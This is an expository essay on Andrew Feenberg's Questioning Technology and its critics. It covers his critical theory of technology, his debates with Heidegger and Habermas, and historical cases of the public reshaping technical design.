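# Andrew Feenberg's Questioning Technology (1999): its argument, its critics and its use in thinking about AI

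## The book and the ideas it starts from

*Questioning Technology* (1999), by the American philosopher Andrew Feenberg, is about how far people can shape the technologies they live with. It is a work in the philosophy of technology, which studies what technology is and how it affects the way people live. Feenberg argues that the design of machines and technical systems embodies social values, that other workable designs usually exist, and that the public can therefore have a say in which ones a society builds. Later writers have applied the book's ideas to digital systems and AI.

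Feenberg, born in 1943, wrote his doctoral dissertation at the University of California, San Diego, under Herbert Marcuse, the German-American philosopher whom the student movements of the 1960s took as a mentor. According to his curriculum vitae, Feenberg was at the University of Paris in 1967–68, and he took part in the May 1968 revolt there. Marcuse worried most about technocracy, the rule of experts and managers who justify their power by the supposed demands of technology and efficiency. Thomson (2000), in *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology*, reads Feenberg's book as continuing Marcuse's search for a way to democratize technology.

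*Questioning Technology* is the third book in a series. In *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991), Feenberg examined the contradictions he saw in Marxist thinking about technology and tried to imagine how a society moving towards socialism would change its machines. He recalls in Feenberg and McCarthy's interview *Technology, culture and critical theory* (2023) that the fall of the Soviet Union led him to ask instead whether a different modernity could grow out of a national culture, with Japan as his main example. He pursues that question throughout *Alternative Modernity* (1995), which also has case histories from medicine and computing. In *Questioning Technology* he returns to the political roots of his position and takes on the major philosophers of technology directly.

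The book has an opening chapter followed by three parts. The first, "The Politicizing of Technology", covers May 1968 and the environmental movement. The second has a deliberately provocative title, "Democratic Rationalization". The German sociologist Max Weber had used "rationalization" for the growth of calculation and control in social life, which he expected to end in an "iron cage" of bureaucracy. Feenberg uses "democratic rationalization" for technical change that is still rational but serves needs the existing hierarchy ignored, or weakens that hierarchy. In the third part, "Technology and Modernity", he argues with other philosophers and sets out his own theory of what technology is. Several chapters began as articles, the earliest from 1978, so the book partly collects two decades of work.

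### Two questions and four theories

Near the start of the book, Feenberg sorts theories of technology by two questions. *What Is Philosophy of Technology?* (Feenberg, 2003), a lecture to Japanese undergraduates, explains the scheme at more length. The first question is whether technology is neutral or carries values of its own. An engineer who takes a device apart will find causes and effects but nothing like a purpose, which suggests that technology is neutral. But devices may hold values as social things, in the same way that a 1,000-yen note is money even though no chemist will find in it what makes it money. The second question is whether people can decide how technology develops. People do the inventing, but theories differ on whether they could have chosen a different next step or can only follow a course set by technology's own laws.

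| | People cannot steer technology | People can steer technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology is neutral** | Determinism | Instrumentalism |
| **Technology carries values** | Substantivism | Critical theory |

Instrumentalism is the everyday view that technology is a neutral tool and its users choose the ends. Feenberg's example is the American slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. Determinists agree that technology is neutral, in the sense that it serves needs all human beings share, but they think its progress drives history and that society has to adapt. Marx, on Feenberg's reading, and the postwar modernization theorists were mostly optimistic determinists.

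Substantivists hold that technology imposes its own way of life, which people cannot steer. Feenberg explains the idea by asking whether technology is more like money, which seems to serve any way of life, or more like religion, which is a commitment to one way of life and excludes others. Substantivists think it is more like religion, because a society that adopts it has chosen efficiency and power over its older values, whether or not anyone meant to.

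The fourth position, Feenberg's own, takes its name from the critical theory of the Frankfurt School, the group of Marxist-influenced thinkers to which Marcuse belonged. Feenberg agrees with the substantivists that technology carries values and with the instrumentalists that people can control it. These claims seem to contradict each other, because the values that substantivists have in mind come with every technology and leave nothing to choose. Feenberg responds that efficiency reveals little about a technology's values, since weapons and medicines can both be efficient. He remarks that all the pictures in a museum have frames, but they do not hang there for that reason. The choice that matters to him also differs in kind from a user's choice of what to do with a tool. A legislature that permits or forbids private guns chooses between two kinds of society, and he thinks citizens can make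 choices of that kind about technology in general.

### Heidegger and Habermas

Feenberg calls his opponents essentialists, meaning that they think technology has one fixed nature, efficient control, whatever its design or setting. His list of them in the preface includes the French social theorist Jacques Ellul, the American philosopher Albert Borgmann, and the two Germans he discusses most, Martin Heidegger and Jürgen Habermas.

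Heidegger used the "essence" of technology to mean the way things show up for people in the modern age, as resources, and not anything about machines. He called this *Gestell*, in English "enframing", and he called the stock of things that await use the "standing reserve". In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Feenberg recalls Heidegger's contrast between a Greek craftsman and a modern dam. The craftsman who makes a chalice brings out something that belongs to his material, whereas the engineers who dam the Rhine start from a plan and treat the river as a supply of power to fit into that plan.

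People fall under enframing too. They come to see themselves as something to optimize, with drugs, cosmetic surgery or, in an example from Feenberg's lecture, self-help books that amount to operating manuals for love, child-rearing and exercise. On Thomson's reading of Heidegger, the greatest danger is that people lose the ability to understand themselves in any other way. Heidegger did not believe that statesmen, scientists or business leaders could direct the process, and he suspected that the wish to master technology was part of the same urge to control. He recommended *Gelassenheit*, or "releasement", which means using devices while staying free enough of them to let them go. He also looked to a new beginning in history that nobody could bring about by planning, and said in his last interview that "only a god can save us."

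Habermas, who belongs to a later generation of the Frankfurt School, starts by distinguishing two kinds of action. His early essay "Technology and Science as Ideology" separates work, which aims at successful control of the world, from interaction, in which people talk to reach a common understanding. He places technology with work and describes its history as one long project of replacing human limbs and faculties with mechanical devices. In his view, a society becomes technocratic when the balance between work and interaction tips too far towards work.

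Habermas later recast this with ideas from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons. Modern societies have to coordinate the actions of many people who cannot talk everything through. Money makes that possible, because a buyer and a seller can trade without sharing beliefs or values. Administrative power does something similar. Habermas calls money and power "media", and he calls the institutions that mainly run on them, such as markets and state administration, the "system". He contrasts the system with the lifeworld, the everyday world of shared meanings in which people live and communicate. The family is the usual example. The distinction is analytic, meaning that every real institution mixes the two. Habermas speaks of the colonization of the lifeworld when the media spread into family life or education and efficiency displaces understanding there. He accepts the media within their proper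 bounds, and his remedy is to keep them there.

Feenberg accepts much of both diagnoses, but he objects that each man takes the technical sphere as given and offers no guidance on how to build it differently. This objection holds only if the technical sphere could be different, so Feenberg turns from philosophy to the sociology and history of technology for evidence that it could.

### Underdetermination and the bicycle

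In the book's fourth chapter, *The Limits of Technical Rationality*, Feenberg breaks determinism into two claims. The first is that technical progress follows a single path from less to more advanced devices, and the second is that social institutions must adapt to the technology of the day. He grants that there is some truth in this. Railways run to timetables, so people who had told the time by the sun and church bells needed watches once the trains came. But he thinks both claims are false, and he uses the example of the bicycle to argue against the first and child labour to argue against the second.

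Feenberg takes the bicycle example from constructivism, the approach in the sociology of technology that explains designs by the social groups that shaped them. Constructivists borrowed their method from the sociology of science, where the "principle of symmetry" holds that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs in the same way, and not treat truth as an explanation of why people came to believe something. Applied to machines, the principle means that historians should not say a design won simply because it worked, since the losing designs often worked as well. This leads to the idea of underdetermination, the claim that technical principles alone do not settle which of several workable designs is adopted. Feenberg adds that some things really do work and others do not.

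In *Democratic Rationalization*, an article version of the same argument, Feenberg separates two meanings of the claim. The first is that a problem may have more workable solutions than anyone needs, so people have to choose among them on other grounds. The second is that the problem itself may change while people are solving it. He thinks the second point is harder to grasp but more conclusive.

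The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker illustrated this with the bicycle of the late nineteenth century. Sporting riders wanted speed and chose the high-wheeler, which had a very large front wheel that made it faster but less stable. Other people wanted safe transport and preferred the "safety", a duller machine with two low wheels of equal size. Pinch and Bijker call this early openness about what a bicycle was for "interpretative flexibility". Feenberg insists that neither design was a stage towards the other, and that riders used the two side by side for years. The high-wheeler now looks like a clumsy early stage on the way to the modern bicycle because the safety won in the end and received all the later improvements.

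Feenberg argues that nobody can measure efficiency before deciding what the output is supposed to be. This is his answer to the objection, which an economist might raise, that the market picked the more efficient machine. His example is MS-DOS, Microsoft's text-based operating system, which was more efficient than Windows for programming and accounting. It lost after secretaries and hobbyists took up computers and wanted something easy to use, which changed the standard of comparison while the two systems were competing.

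Feenberg's bicycle example shows convincingly that people read a single track of development back into the past. It is weaker evidence that a society could have stayed with the other design because, as Feenberg himself reports, manufacturers eventually made specialized safety bicycles for racing, and the high-wheeler then had little left to offer. That gives determinism some support. His example in the 2023 interview is better in one way, because it compares two machines for the same job. Gas and electric refrigerators started out about equal, and many people thought gas was the better design. Feenberg says electricity won largely because the electrical industry was more concentrated and had more political influence, and builders put up new housing without gas lines. He mentions this only in passing and does not develop it into a full history.

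### The technical code and child labour

Constructivists call the end of such a contest "closure". The winning design then becomes the model for its field, and engineers learn its standards along with the related skills and procedures. Some of these standards are purely technical, but others directly reflect social values that engineers state in technical terms. Feenberg calls this second group the "technical code" (p. 88). For the bicycle the code was safety, which required a seat well behind a small front wheel. Engineers could follow that rule without thinking about the women and older riders whose wishes had shaped it. If the field had classed its machines as fast or slow instead of safe or unsafe, the high-wheeler could have won.

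Feenberg's more serious example is child labour. Old photographs of child factory workers show machines built to a child's height. To the engineers who designed them, the workers' height was simply a fact to design for. When Parliament debated the Factory Bill of 1844, factory owners treated child labour as a necessity of the technology. They said it would be inefficient to have grown men do what children did as well or better. Sir J. Graham, whom Feenberg presents as the owners' spokesman, warned that shorter hours for women and children would upset the schedule on which machinery paid for itself, lower wages, and prove "fatal" in competition with foreign manufacturers.

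Parliament restricted the working day, children left the factories, and British industry continued. Factory work became more intense. Children became learners and consumers, and they entered the labour market later with more skill and discipline, which designers of machinery soon took for granted. Engineers today design tools and workplaces for adult hands and heights, and they see this as simple ergonomics. Feenberg argues that this design standard rests on a political decision, which people have no reason to remember when they apply the standard.

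This history illustrates a technical code very well, but it is a somewhat weaker refutation of the owners. Feenberg asks whether defying the supposed imperatives of technology harmed industry and answers "Not at all", but he gives no figures for wages, prices or output after the reforms. The history does show that the predicted ruin did not come and that the machines changed to suit the law. Feenberg also concedes in a footnote that manufacturers can now escape such laws by having children abroad make sports shoes and circuit boards, so the old arrangement has partly moved abroad rather than ended altogether.

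Feenberg extends the idea to the assembly line, which raises output by breaking work into unskilled steps and letting managers set the pace. In his view, the assembly line counts as progress only where managers impose discipline on workers. He thinks that if workers' councils ran the economy, engineers would look for other ways to raise productivity. That may well be right, but it is a conjecture about a society that does not exist, and the child labour case gives his argument much stronger support.

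### Planners and the people who live with their plans

If values enter designs in this way, it matters who can notice them. In the preface to *Questioning Technology*, Feenberg distinguishes people in a dominant position towards a technical system from people in a subordinate one. People in the dominant position plan the system and see the world much as the essentialists describe, as material to arrange efficiently. Everyone else carries out those plans or lives with the results, and tries to fit the technology into the rest of their lives. The same person can be in one position at work and in the other at home. Feenberg adapted the idea from the Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács, who wrote that a degree of exploitation is only a quantity in the capitalist's calculations but concerns the worker's whole existence. A manager may see a new machine as more efficient, while the worker who has to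 run it also notices that it takes away skill and initiative.

Philosophers of technology like simple examples, such as Heidegger's hammer, but Feenberg proposes the house. A builder sees a modern house as a set of electrical, heating, plumbing and communications systems. Its residents hide many of the devices, put up traditional facades, and make the place their own in ways that have little to do with efficiency. The house serves a purpose by sheltering them from the weather, but that is only part of what makes it a home.

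An essentialist could reply that the example can be divided into the wiring, which is technology, and the warmth and welcome, which belong to the lifeworld. Feenberg accepts this distinction as a tool of analysis and says there would be no engineering disciplines without it, but he rejects treating the two parts as separate kinds of thing. Someone who comes home on a cold evening knows that the warmth is electric and also feels welcome, as part of the same experience.

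An essentialist could accept this point about experience and still say that the feeling is not part of the technology. Feenberg's stronger reason is historical. How people interpret the devices they live with influences how designers build the next ones, so a device at any stage of its development contains meanings that came from its past users, including some that its current engineers have never had to think about.

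## The philosophical argument: Heidegger, Habermas and instrumentalization theory

In the third part of *Questioning Technology*, Feenberg argues that Heidegger and Habermas define technology without the meanings people give to their devices. If those meanings end up in later designs, such a definition leaves out part of its subject. Feenberg also thinks that each philosopher described something real, and he builds much of his own instrumentalization theory from their ideas.

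### Heidegger and the choice between designs

Feenberg mainly objects that Heidegger's account is too abstract to distinguish one technology from another. Heidegger treats electricity and atom bombs, or farming methods and the Holocaust, as expressions of the same enframing, so his account doesn't help anyone decide which power station to build or how to build it.

In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Feenberg asks whether enframing is an attitude towards devices or something in the devices. If it is an attitude, people could gain the free relation to technology that Heidegger wanted without changing any machines, and Feenberg thinks a generation of environmental politics has shown that the machines need changing. Heidegger's defenders answer that enframing shapes the material world much as religion shaped the medieval one, making power plants today's Gothic cathedrals. If so, Heidegger's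 critique should help people choose between designs. He objected, for example, that modern technology stores up nature's powers, which seems to favour machines that draw on those powers more gently. Feenberg finds no sign that Heidegger took this step, and says in a note that he would change his mind if someone showed him how Heidegger expected actual devices to change.

Albert Borgmann makes the critique more concrete by arguing that modern devices separate what they supply from the effort and company that used to go with it. A furnace heats the house out of sight, whereas a wood stove stood in the middle of the room and somebody had to fetch the wood. Fast food lets people eat without sitting down to dinner together. Feenberg accepts much of this, but he says that Borgmann, too, never makes clear whether the problem lies in the devices or in how people use them. He also says that Borgmann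 does not consider that designers might build devices that keep people involved.

### Thomson's defence

Thomson, who has since written *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025), thinks Feenberg has misunderstood the word "essence". Since Plato, it has meant something that permanently endures. Heidegger rejected that sense and used the word almost as a verb, for the way things show up in a particular period. Enframing is the essence of technology in Heidegger's sense, so it has a history. Thomson points out that Feenberg calls for "a historical concept of essence" (p. 201) in his last chapter, which puts him closer to Heidegger than he acknowledges.

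Thomson also denies that Heidegger was a fatalist. Heidegger called enframing a destiny, but he hoped for a new beginning in history, which he could not have done if he had thought enframing inescapable. Thomson also rejects Feenberg's translation of releasement, at one point, as "resignation and passivity" (p. 184). His example of releasement is the Amish, North American religious communities that limit their use of modern technology. They may live with a new device for years before deciding whether it will strengthen or divide the community. They have accepted electric barbecues and refused cars, and they leave mobile phones in the outhouse overnight so that calls don't interrupt home life. Thomson concludes that people should be able to let go of any device they use, but he admits that pacemakers and hearing aids show that this criterion needs more work.

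The Amish do show that releasement can be active, but their example supports Feenberg at least as much as Heidegger, because they judge each device separately by its effect on their solidarity. No one could infer from the idea of enframing that a barbecue passes this test and a car fails it. Thomson also grants that Heidegger's thought probably leaves no room for a democratic technology, though he attributes this to Heidegger's low opinion of democracy rather than to fatalism.

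In his first reply, *Constructivism and technology critique* (2000), Feenberg concedes that Heidegger began to describe how people live with technical things day to day, though he still finds Heidegger's work clouded by nostalgia. He had already conceded part of this in the book, where he calls it Heidegger's "undeniable insight" (p. 198) that making something always involves letting it be, because makers have to respond to meanings they cannot simply impose.

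Thomson wrote a second paper, *What's Wrong with Being a Technological Essentialist?*, for one of the *Symposia on Questioning Technology* that academic societies held in 1999 and 2000. He divides Feenberg's accusation into three charges:

- **Ahistoricism** is the belief that technology has a timeless essence. Thomson says that Heidegger believed the opposite, and that Feenberg's own historical view follows Heidegger's.
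- **Substantivism** is a charge Thomson accepts. He thinks Heidegger had a plausible answer to it in his suspicion of the wish to master technology.
- **One-dimensionalism** is the belief that every device expresses the same essence. Thomson agrees that Heidegger held it, but thinks it harmless, since it did not oblige him to reject devices wholesale.

A reviewer of Thomson's later book *Heidegger on Ontotheology* agrees that Heidegger's position should not be called "ahistoricism" without qualification, but suspects that Heidegger may still not be concrete enough for Feenberg's purposes.

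Feenberg answered Thomson in *The Ontic and the Ontological in Heidegger's Philosophy of Technology* (2000). In Heidegger's vocabulary, an "ontic" claim is about particular things, and an "ontological" claim is about what it is for anything to be. Thomson concedes that Heidegger judged some particular technologies badly, but treats those ontic mistakes as separate from his ontology. Feenberg finds Thomson persuasive on several points but not on this one, which he considers the most important. He argues that Heidegger made these mistakes because his ontology was flawed, so we can't discard them and keep the theory unchanged.

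Thomson has the stronger argument about history and fate, and Feenberg would have done better to drop the suggestion that Heidegger's "essence" is timeless. But Feenberg's original objection still holds, because an essence can change from one age to the next and still give no help to people who must choose between two designs in the same age.

### Habermas and the missing medium

Chapter 7 draws on Feenberg's article *Marcuse or Habermas* (1996), which starts from a dispute between the two men. Marcuse hoped for a new science and technology that would treat nature as another subject rather than as raw material. Habermas called this a romantic myth because it applies the model of human conversation to things that people can only use. Feenberg thinks Habermas misread Marcuse, who "does not recommend chatting with nature" and meant that technology should respect the potential of natural things.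 But he agrees with Habermas that this doesn't require a new science. Environmentalists have shown that people can reform technology gradually, using existing technical principles.

Feenberg is surprised that technology then drops out of Habermas's work. The word does not appear in the index of Habermas's major book, *The Theory of Communicative Action*. Habermas recognizes money and power as media, and Feenberg thinks technology belongs beside them because it also coordinates large numbers of people without discussion. Passengers on a railway need only follow the rules and the map, and in a well-designed factory the layout of the equipment makes the workers' jobs fit together. So Feenberg adds technology to the chart in which Habermas defines the media.

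| | Money | Power | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it offers** | Utility | Effectiveness | Productivity |
| **What it demands** | Something of equal value | Obedience to decisions | Compliance with instructions |
| **What backs it up** | Something people have faith in, such as gold | Means of enforcement | The natural consequences of error |

A driver who takes the wrong side of the road, for instance, risks an accident whether or not the police are watching.

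One objection is that technology acts on nature, while money and power act on people. Feenberg replies that technology does both, since a lock holds a door shut and also signals that people have no right to enter. Torben Hviid Nielsen and Thomas Krogh suggested to him another objection, that technology is too closely tied to money and power to count as a separate medium and is better understood as the means by which they spread. Feenberg answers that money and power are just as closely tied to each other, since each can be used to get the other, yet Habermas can still distinguish them in theory.

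If technology is a medium like money and power, as Feenberg argues, then Habermas's worry about the colonization of the lifeworld applies to it too. Feenberg's example is the medical campaign against breastfeeding in the 1930s and 1940s. Doctors wrongly believed that formula was healthier. Their advice complicated the care of babies and opened a huge market for formula. In countries without clean water, formula use spread diarrhoea, which required more medical treatment.

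Habermas could accept all this without changing much else in his theory, but Feenberg's other objection is harder to accommodate. Habermas asks only how far the media should reach, while Feenberg wants to criticize their design even where they belong. He compares a technical system to a culturally biased test. The examiners may mark every paper fairly, but the test's language or supposedly familiar questions favour one group. The bias lies in the relation between the test and the people who take it, so nobody will find it by studying the test alone. Feenberg calls this "formal bias" and thinks a machine can have it while working exactly as its engineers intended.

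Feenberg imagines Habermas replying that this confuses a principle with its application. People misapply ethical principles too, and nobody concludes that the principles are biased. Feenberg answers that someone who applies the principle of fairness selectively is being unfair, so people can use the principle itself to criticize the abuse. They can't use efficiency in the same way, because a change in the workplace may raise the return on capital and make the job more painful without violating the standard of efficiency. To object, people need moral standards, and they can hardly apply those while they believe that the design is neutral.

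This is Feenberg's best argument against Habermas. It does not depend on whether technology is a medium, and Habermas once accepted its starting point. In an early essay he wrote that science gives no grounds for choosing between technologies that work equally well, so the choice has to be based on values.

### Four pairs

Feenberg keeps Heidegger's and Habermas's accounts of technical action but treats them as describing only half of it. He calls this half "primary instrumentalization", the step that strips things and people of their context so that they can serve a technical function. "Secondary instrumentalization" is the step that fits those functions into a working device, a social setting and people's lives. In the last chapter (pp. 202–208), he divides each step into four parts and pairs each part of the first with one of the second.

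| Primary instrumentalization | Secondary instrumentalization |
|---|---|
| **Decontextualization:** separating a thing from the place where people found it | **Systematization:** combining it with other parts and fitting it to its surroundings |
| **Reductionism:** keeping only its useful qualities | **Mediation:** giving it ethical and aesthetic qualities that suit the society |
| **Autonomization:** protecting the person who acts from the effects of the action | **Vocation:** the way technical work forms the person who does it |
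| **Positioning:** taking advantage of how things or people already behave | **Initiative:** what people under technical control do on their own account |

Decontextualization and reductionism come from Heidegger and concern the object, the thing that people turn into a resource. Autonomization and positioning come from Habermas and concern the subject, the person who tries to get a result. Feng and Feenberg (2008), in *Thinking About Design*, use the refrigerator to illustrate the two steps. Most of the pairs fit the refrigerator well, though Feng and Feenberg do not apply them to it one by one.

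Feenberg's example of decontextualization is someone who makes a wheel from a tree trunk, taking the trunk's roundness and using it far from the forest. Refrigerator engineers do much the same with the fact that some fluids absorb heat when they evaporate. To keep milk cold, they must also combine the fluid with a motor, electric circuits and an insulated cabinet, and connect the whole to a power supply, which is what Feenberg calls systematization.

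A tree trunk that is made into a wheel no longer gives shade or shelters animals, and Feenberg calls this loss reductionism. Refrigerator makers once routinely used gases called CFCs without considering what they did after escaping into the atmosphere. When environmentalists made the case that CFCs endangered the ozone layer, they reopened the question of how to cool a refrigerator, and the answer now had to meet an ethical demand. Feenberg calls this mediation. Both concepts also apply to the size of refrigerators. Feng and Feenberg note that refrigerators tend to be smaller where people walk to the shops every day than where they drive once a week, a difference that physics doesn't explain.

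Autonomization is easiest to see in hunting, where a hunter who shoots a rabbit feels only a slight pressure on the shoulder. A family with a CFC refrigerator felt even less of the harm the appliance did. Vocation is the opposite, since a person who hunts for a living acquires the skills and attitudes of a hunter. A refrigeration engineer also learns a craft, but the family mostly plugs the appliance in, so the idea of vocation is more useful for understanding work than household goods.

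Feenberg explains positioning by quoting Francis Bacon's remark that people must obey nature in order to command it. Refrigerator manufacturers cannot change the physics of evaporation, so they use it. They cannot control their customers like machines either, but they can profit from the habit of driving to the supermarket once a week by selling refrigerators that suit it. Initiative covers what customers do that nobody planned for them, such as keeping medicines or camera film in the refrigerator, or campaigning against CFCs.

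Feng and Feenberg argue that values enter technology gradually. An electric motor can be used in almost any device and commits its maker to very little. As engineers combine parts, they have to meet more demands, and the finished device suits one kind of society better than another. This helps explain why technology looks neutral to someone who thinks mainly about the parts.

Feenberg also explains why philosophers noticed only the primary step. He argues that capitalist firms escaped many of the older duties to workers and places, and resisted secondary instrumentalization wherever it threatened their control. Heidegger and Habermas mistook this one arrangement for technology in general. The obvious objection is that the Soviet Union was not capitalist and treated workers and nature no better. Feenberg replies that it imported capitalist machines and management methods. That may be true,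 but he still has no example of an industrial society that did things differently. He admits that neither communism nor any other modern alternative has produced a fundamentally different set of devices, and rests his case on smaller differences that he thinks may grow.

### Concretization and the cost of values

Feenberg grants that making technology cleaner or more humane often means giving up some efficiency. A filter on a factory chimney, for example, cleans the air but adds nothing to what the factory makes. A reader could accept the four pairs and still think that this trade-off always occurs, so that a society that cares a great deal about such values will be poorer.

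His answer uses the idea of "concretization" from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who held that technologies advance when a single structure comes to serve several demands at once. The metal skin of a car, for example, keeps out the weather and also reduces air resistance. A well-designed house has windows positioned to gather heat from the sun as well as light. The builders' concern about energy does not make the house worse, because that concern is part of what makes the house work.

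Engineers can rank designs as more or less concrete by technical standards, so concretization is ordinary technical progress. If concretization can accommodate the needs of nature and workers, a demand for cleaner or more humane technology may lead to a better machine. Feenberg applies this to factory work. Craftsmen's tools were designed around the people who used them, while industrial machines took the skill out of the job. Some writers on management argue that machines work best when they draw on the intelligence of their operators, which would also require managers to share decisions. Feenberg thought computers were making such arrangements more common.

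Concretization shows that designs can serve values without reducing efficiency, but not that such a design exists for every reasonable demand. Chemists and engineers have to find out whether another fluid cools as well as a CFC, and no philosopher could have promised them that one would. Where a trade-off remains, Feenberg can repeat that efficiency depends on what people count as output, but somebody still has to persuade the public that the new output is worth the sacrifice.

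### What was new, and whether it holds together

Most parts of this theory predate *Questioning Technology*. Feenberg's 1996 article refers readers to chapter 8 of *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991) for both formal bias and secondary instrumentalization, and *From Essentialism to Constructivism* already has all four pairs and the discussion of concretization. The 1999 book joined the theory to the politics of its earlier chapters. The French thinker Michel de Certeau distinguished the strategies of people who run a system from the tactics of people who have to live inside it. Feenberg uses this distinction to argue that Heidegger unknowingly described technology as a systems manager sees it (p. 197). On this reading, primary instrumentalization is how technology looks to those who manage it, and the people who live inside the system do much of the secondary instrumentalization.

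Fernando Elichirigoity reviewed the book in *Social Studies of Science* (2000) under the title "On failing to reach escape velocity beyond modernity", and Feenberg replied with "Will the Real Posthuman Please Stand Up!" Feenberg had already explained in 1996 why he would not give up the idea of modernity. He argued that even Bruno Latour, the French sociologist who wrote *We Have Never Been Modern*, had to bring in substitutes for the distinction between modern and premodern societies.

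Stump (2000) raises a more basic problem in *Socially constructed technology*. He agrees with Feenberg that the work of historians and sociologists refutes essentialism, but he does not think Feenberg can then combine constructivism with his own account of technology's essence. Feenberg replies in *Constructivism and technology critique* that he takes much less from each side than Stump supposes. He keeps mainly essentialism's analysis of the basic technical relation to the world and constructivism's historical methods for showing how people turn that relation into actual devices. In *Critical Constructivism*, he later describes his sources as an "eclectic combination".

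The reply works as long as the primary step covers only a few features that all technical action shares, such as taking things out of context. Those features do not determine the design of any particular machine, so historians still have to explain it. But Feng and Feenberg later acknowledge that even the simplest technical elements can carry "quite a bit of social content" when they come out of a long technical tradition. The distinction between the two steps is therefore only analytical. Feenberg criticizes Habermas for treating a similar distinction, between system and lifeworld, as a division between separate institutions, and he has to avoid doing the same with his own.

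## The historical cases: can the public change technology, and is that democracy?

Feenberg's theory allows for technologies that serve more people than the present ones do, but only historical cases can show whether the public can get them. Feenberg calls technology "ambivalent", meaning that technical progress does not by itself determine who holds power. He states this as two principles (p. 76). The first, the "conservation of hierarchy", is that people in charge can generally keep their position as new technology comes in. Feenberg thinks this explains why power in the advanced capitalist countries stayed in much the same hands through generations of enormous technical change. The second is that new technology also makes democratic rationalization possible, which can weaken the hierarchy. Together the principles are compatible with almost any outcome, so Feenberg needs cases to show that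 the democratic one occurs.

He traces this view to the late 1960s, when he thinks the public became less willing to leave its affairs to experts. One chapter covers the revolt of May 1968 in France, where students and workers rejected technocracy and demanded self-management, the control of institutions by the people who work and study in them. Another covers a dispute between two American biologists about the causes of environmental damage. Paul Ehrlich mainly blamed population growth, while Barry Commoner mainly blamed the production technologies industry had adopted since the Second World War. If Commoner was right, societies could reduce the damage by choosing other ways of making things, which makes technology a political question. In *Do We Need a Critical Theory of Technology*, his reply to a critic, Feenberg counts both episodes among the events that made people think critically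 about technology.

### How outsiders influence a design

In *Escaping the Iron Cage, or, Subversive Rationalization and Democratic Theory*, an article that overlaps with the book, Feenberg (1998) explains how people without power can change a system that others designed to control them. He compares such a system to a game in which the strongest player also chooses the rules. Managers have "operational autonomy", the freedom to decide how the organization runs without consulting the people it affects, and they tend to choose technologies that preserve this freedom. But no plan covers every detail of the work, so workers and users have to improvise when the plan breaks down. Feenberg calls the freedom this gives them their "margin of maneuver". They may use it to slow the pace of work or make unauthorized improvements. A strong management can absorb these moves, but one that has to compromise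 for a long time may gradually lose control.

In chapter 5, Feenberg describes three ways the public influences design. One is public controversy, in which people affected by a technology protest until companies or officials negotiate. Another is what he calls creative appropriation, in which users find a use the designers never planned. The third is dialogue between experts and laypeople, including participatory design, in which future users help design a product. Feenberg calls struggles over design "technical politics", which is also the title of Kirkpatrick's book about his theory (2020).

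Feenberg's *Comments* (2008) discusses a later example of design through dialogue, Bram Bos's work on new systems for Dutch chicken farming that were meant to suit farmers, consumers and the hens. Bos and his colleagues offered farmers the designs to widen their sense of what was possible, not as finished solutions. Feenberg liked the project but asked who had wanted it. Farmers were not the main advocates of reform, so he suspected that the Dutch state had supported the work because the public was worried about food safety and the treatment of animals. If so, consumers prompted the change, even though experts carried it out.

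In *Agency and Citizenship in a Technological Society*, Feenberg (2011) answers the objection that laypeople don't know enough to interfere by arguing that every speciality has blind spots. He agrees that nobody wants to settle the design of bridges by referendum. But an engineer may design an excellent machine that damages its operators' health, and the operators are likely to notice first. He also points to childbirth. In the 1970s, women demanded that a partner or friend be allowed into the delivery room. Doctors resisted and exaggerated the risks, but the practice is now routine.

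Feenberg thinks professionals forget such episodes because the protests succeed, just as engineers forgot the politics behind machines built for adults. This is plausible and helps explain why public influence on technology is easy to overlook. But the childbirth example was a success, and a fair test of lay judgement would also need cases where the public was wrong. Feenberg admits that the public makes mistakes and says people learn to take part in decisions only by being given responsibility for them.

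### Teletel, drug trials and ramps

The French telephone company launched its Teletel network in the early 1980s to give households access to databases. It feared that people would reject anything that resembled office equipment, so it designed the terminal, the Minitel, to look like an accessory to the home telephone. Feenberg argues that this disguise gave some users the idea that they ought to be able to talk to each other. Soon after the network opened, users hacked it and turned it into a very popular messaging system. Teletel had millions of users, and many used it mainly for anonymous chat, in search of amusement, companionship and sex. The company's engineers had set out to improve the flow of information in France and had not intended any of this.

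Teletel is good evidence for underdetermination. The same wires and terminals could support an information service or a meeting place, and engineering alone did not determine which Teletel would be. Feenberg says the same thing happened on the Internet, whose creators built it for sharing time on mainframe computers.

Feenberg's medical case concerns AIDS patients before the disease had an effective treatment. Doppelt's *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require* describes the drug-testing rules they faced, which treated a clinical trial purely as research. Researchers admitted only as many patients as the statistics required, gave some of them placebos, and excluded people who had already taken part in other trials. The rules had a humane purpose too, since they protected desperate people from false hope and exploitation. Patients and activists attacked the rules, demanded hearings and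 negotiated changes. They had some success in widening access to experimental drugs and in changing how researchers designed trials.

Feenberg argues that the activists were right on medicine's own terms. Doctors have a duty to care for patients even when they cannot cure them, and he cites evidence that taking part in a trial can itself be a form of care. The activists could therefore use the profession's ethical code against its technical code. Feenberg accepts that trials exist mainly to produce knowledge, and he does not claim that dying patients have a right to join them. He says only that good medicine should "design experiments that serve patients while simultaneously serving science" (p. 141). Doppelt adds that the case for treating trials as care is strong for people with incurable illnesses but has little bearing on someone who wants to test a cream for a skin rash.

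Feenberg calls access for disabled people his most "compelling" example (p. 141). A high kerb works well for people on foot but stops a wheelchair. As long as people saw disability as a private misfortune, a street designer could leave out ramps and still have done the job properly. Disabled people organized and demanded to move around freely, and the law now treats this as a right, so taxpayers have to pay to convert pavements and public buildings. Feenberg says that the new kerb represents more people's interests than the old one did, but he does not describe it as neutral.

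The ramp is the clearest of these changes because anyone can compare the old and new designs and see whom the old one excluded. The drug trials are a harder case because patients and researchers both had good reasons for what they wanted.

### From campaigns to institutions

All these changes came from people who happened to share a problem. In chapter 6, Feenberg considers how influence like theirs could become a normal part of government and working life. He agrees with the American political theorist Benjamin Barber that democracy needs active citizens, not just voters. But most democratic institutions group people by where they live, and the users of a network or the patients with a disease may live anywhere.

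Feenberg's solution is that technologies create their own publics. He uses the term "participant interests" for the interests people have because a technology affects them as users, workers, patients or neighbours. In his lecture, he explains that car owners discover an interest in better roads, and people who fall ill beside a motorway discover one in clean air. Both groups now have a reason to organize around something they had little reason to think about before.

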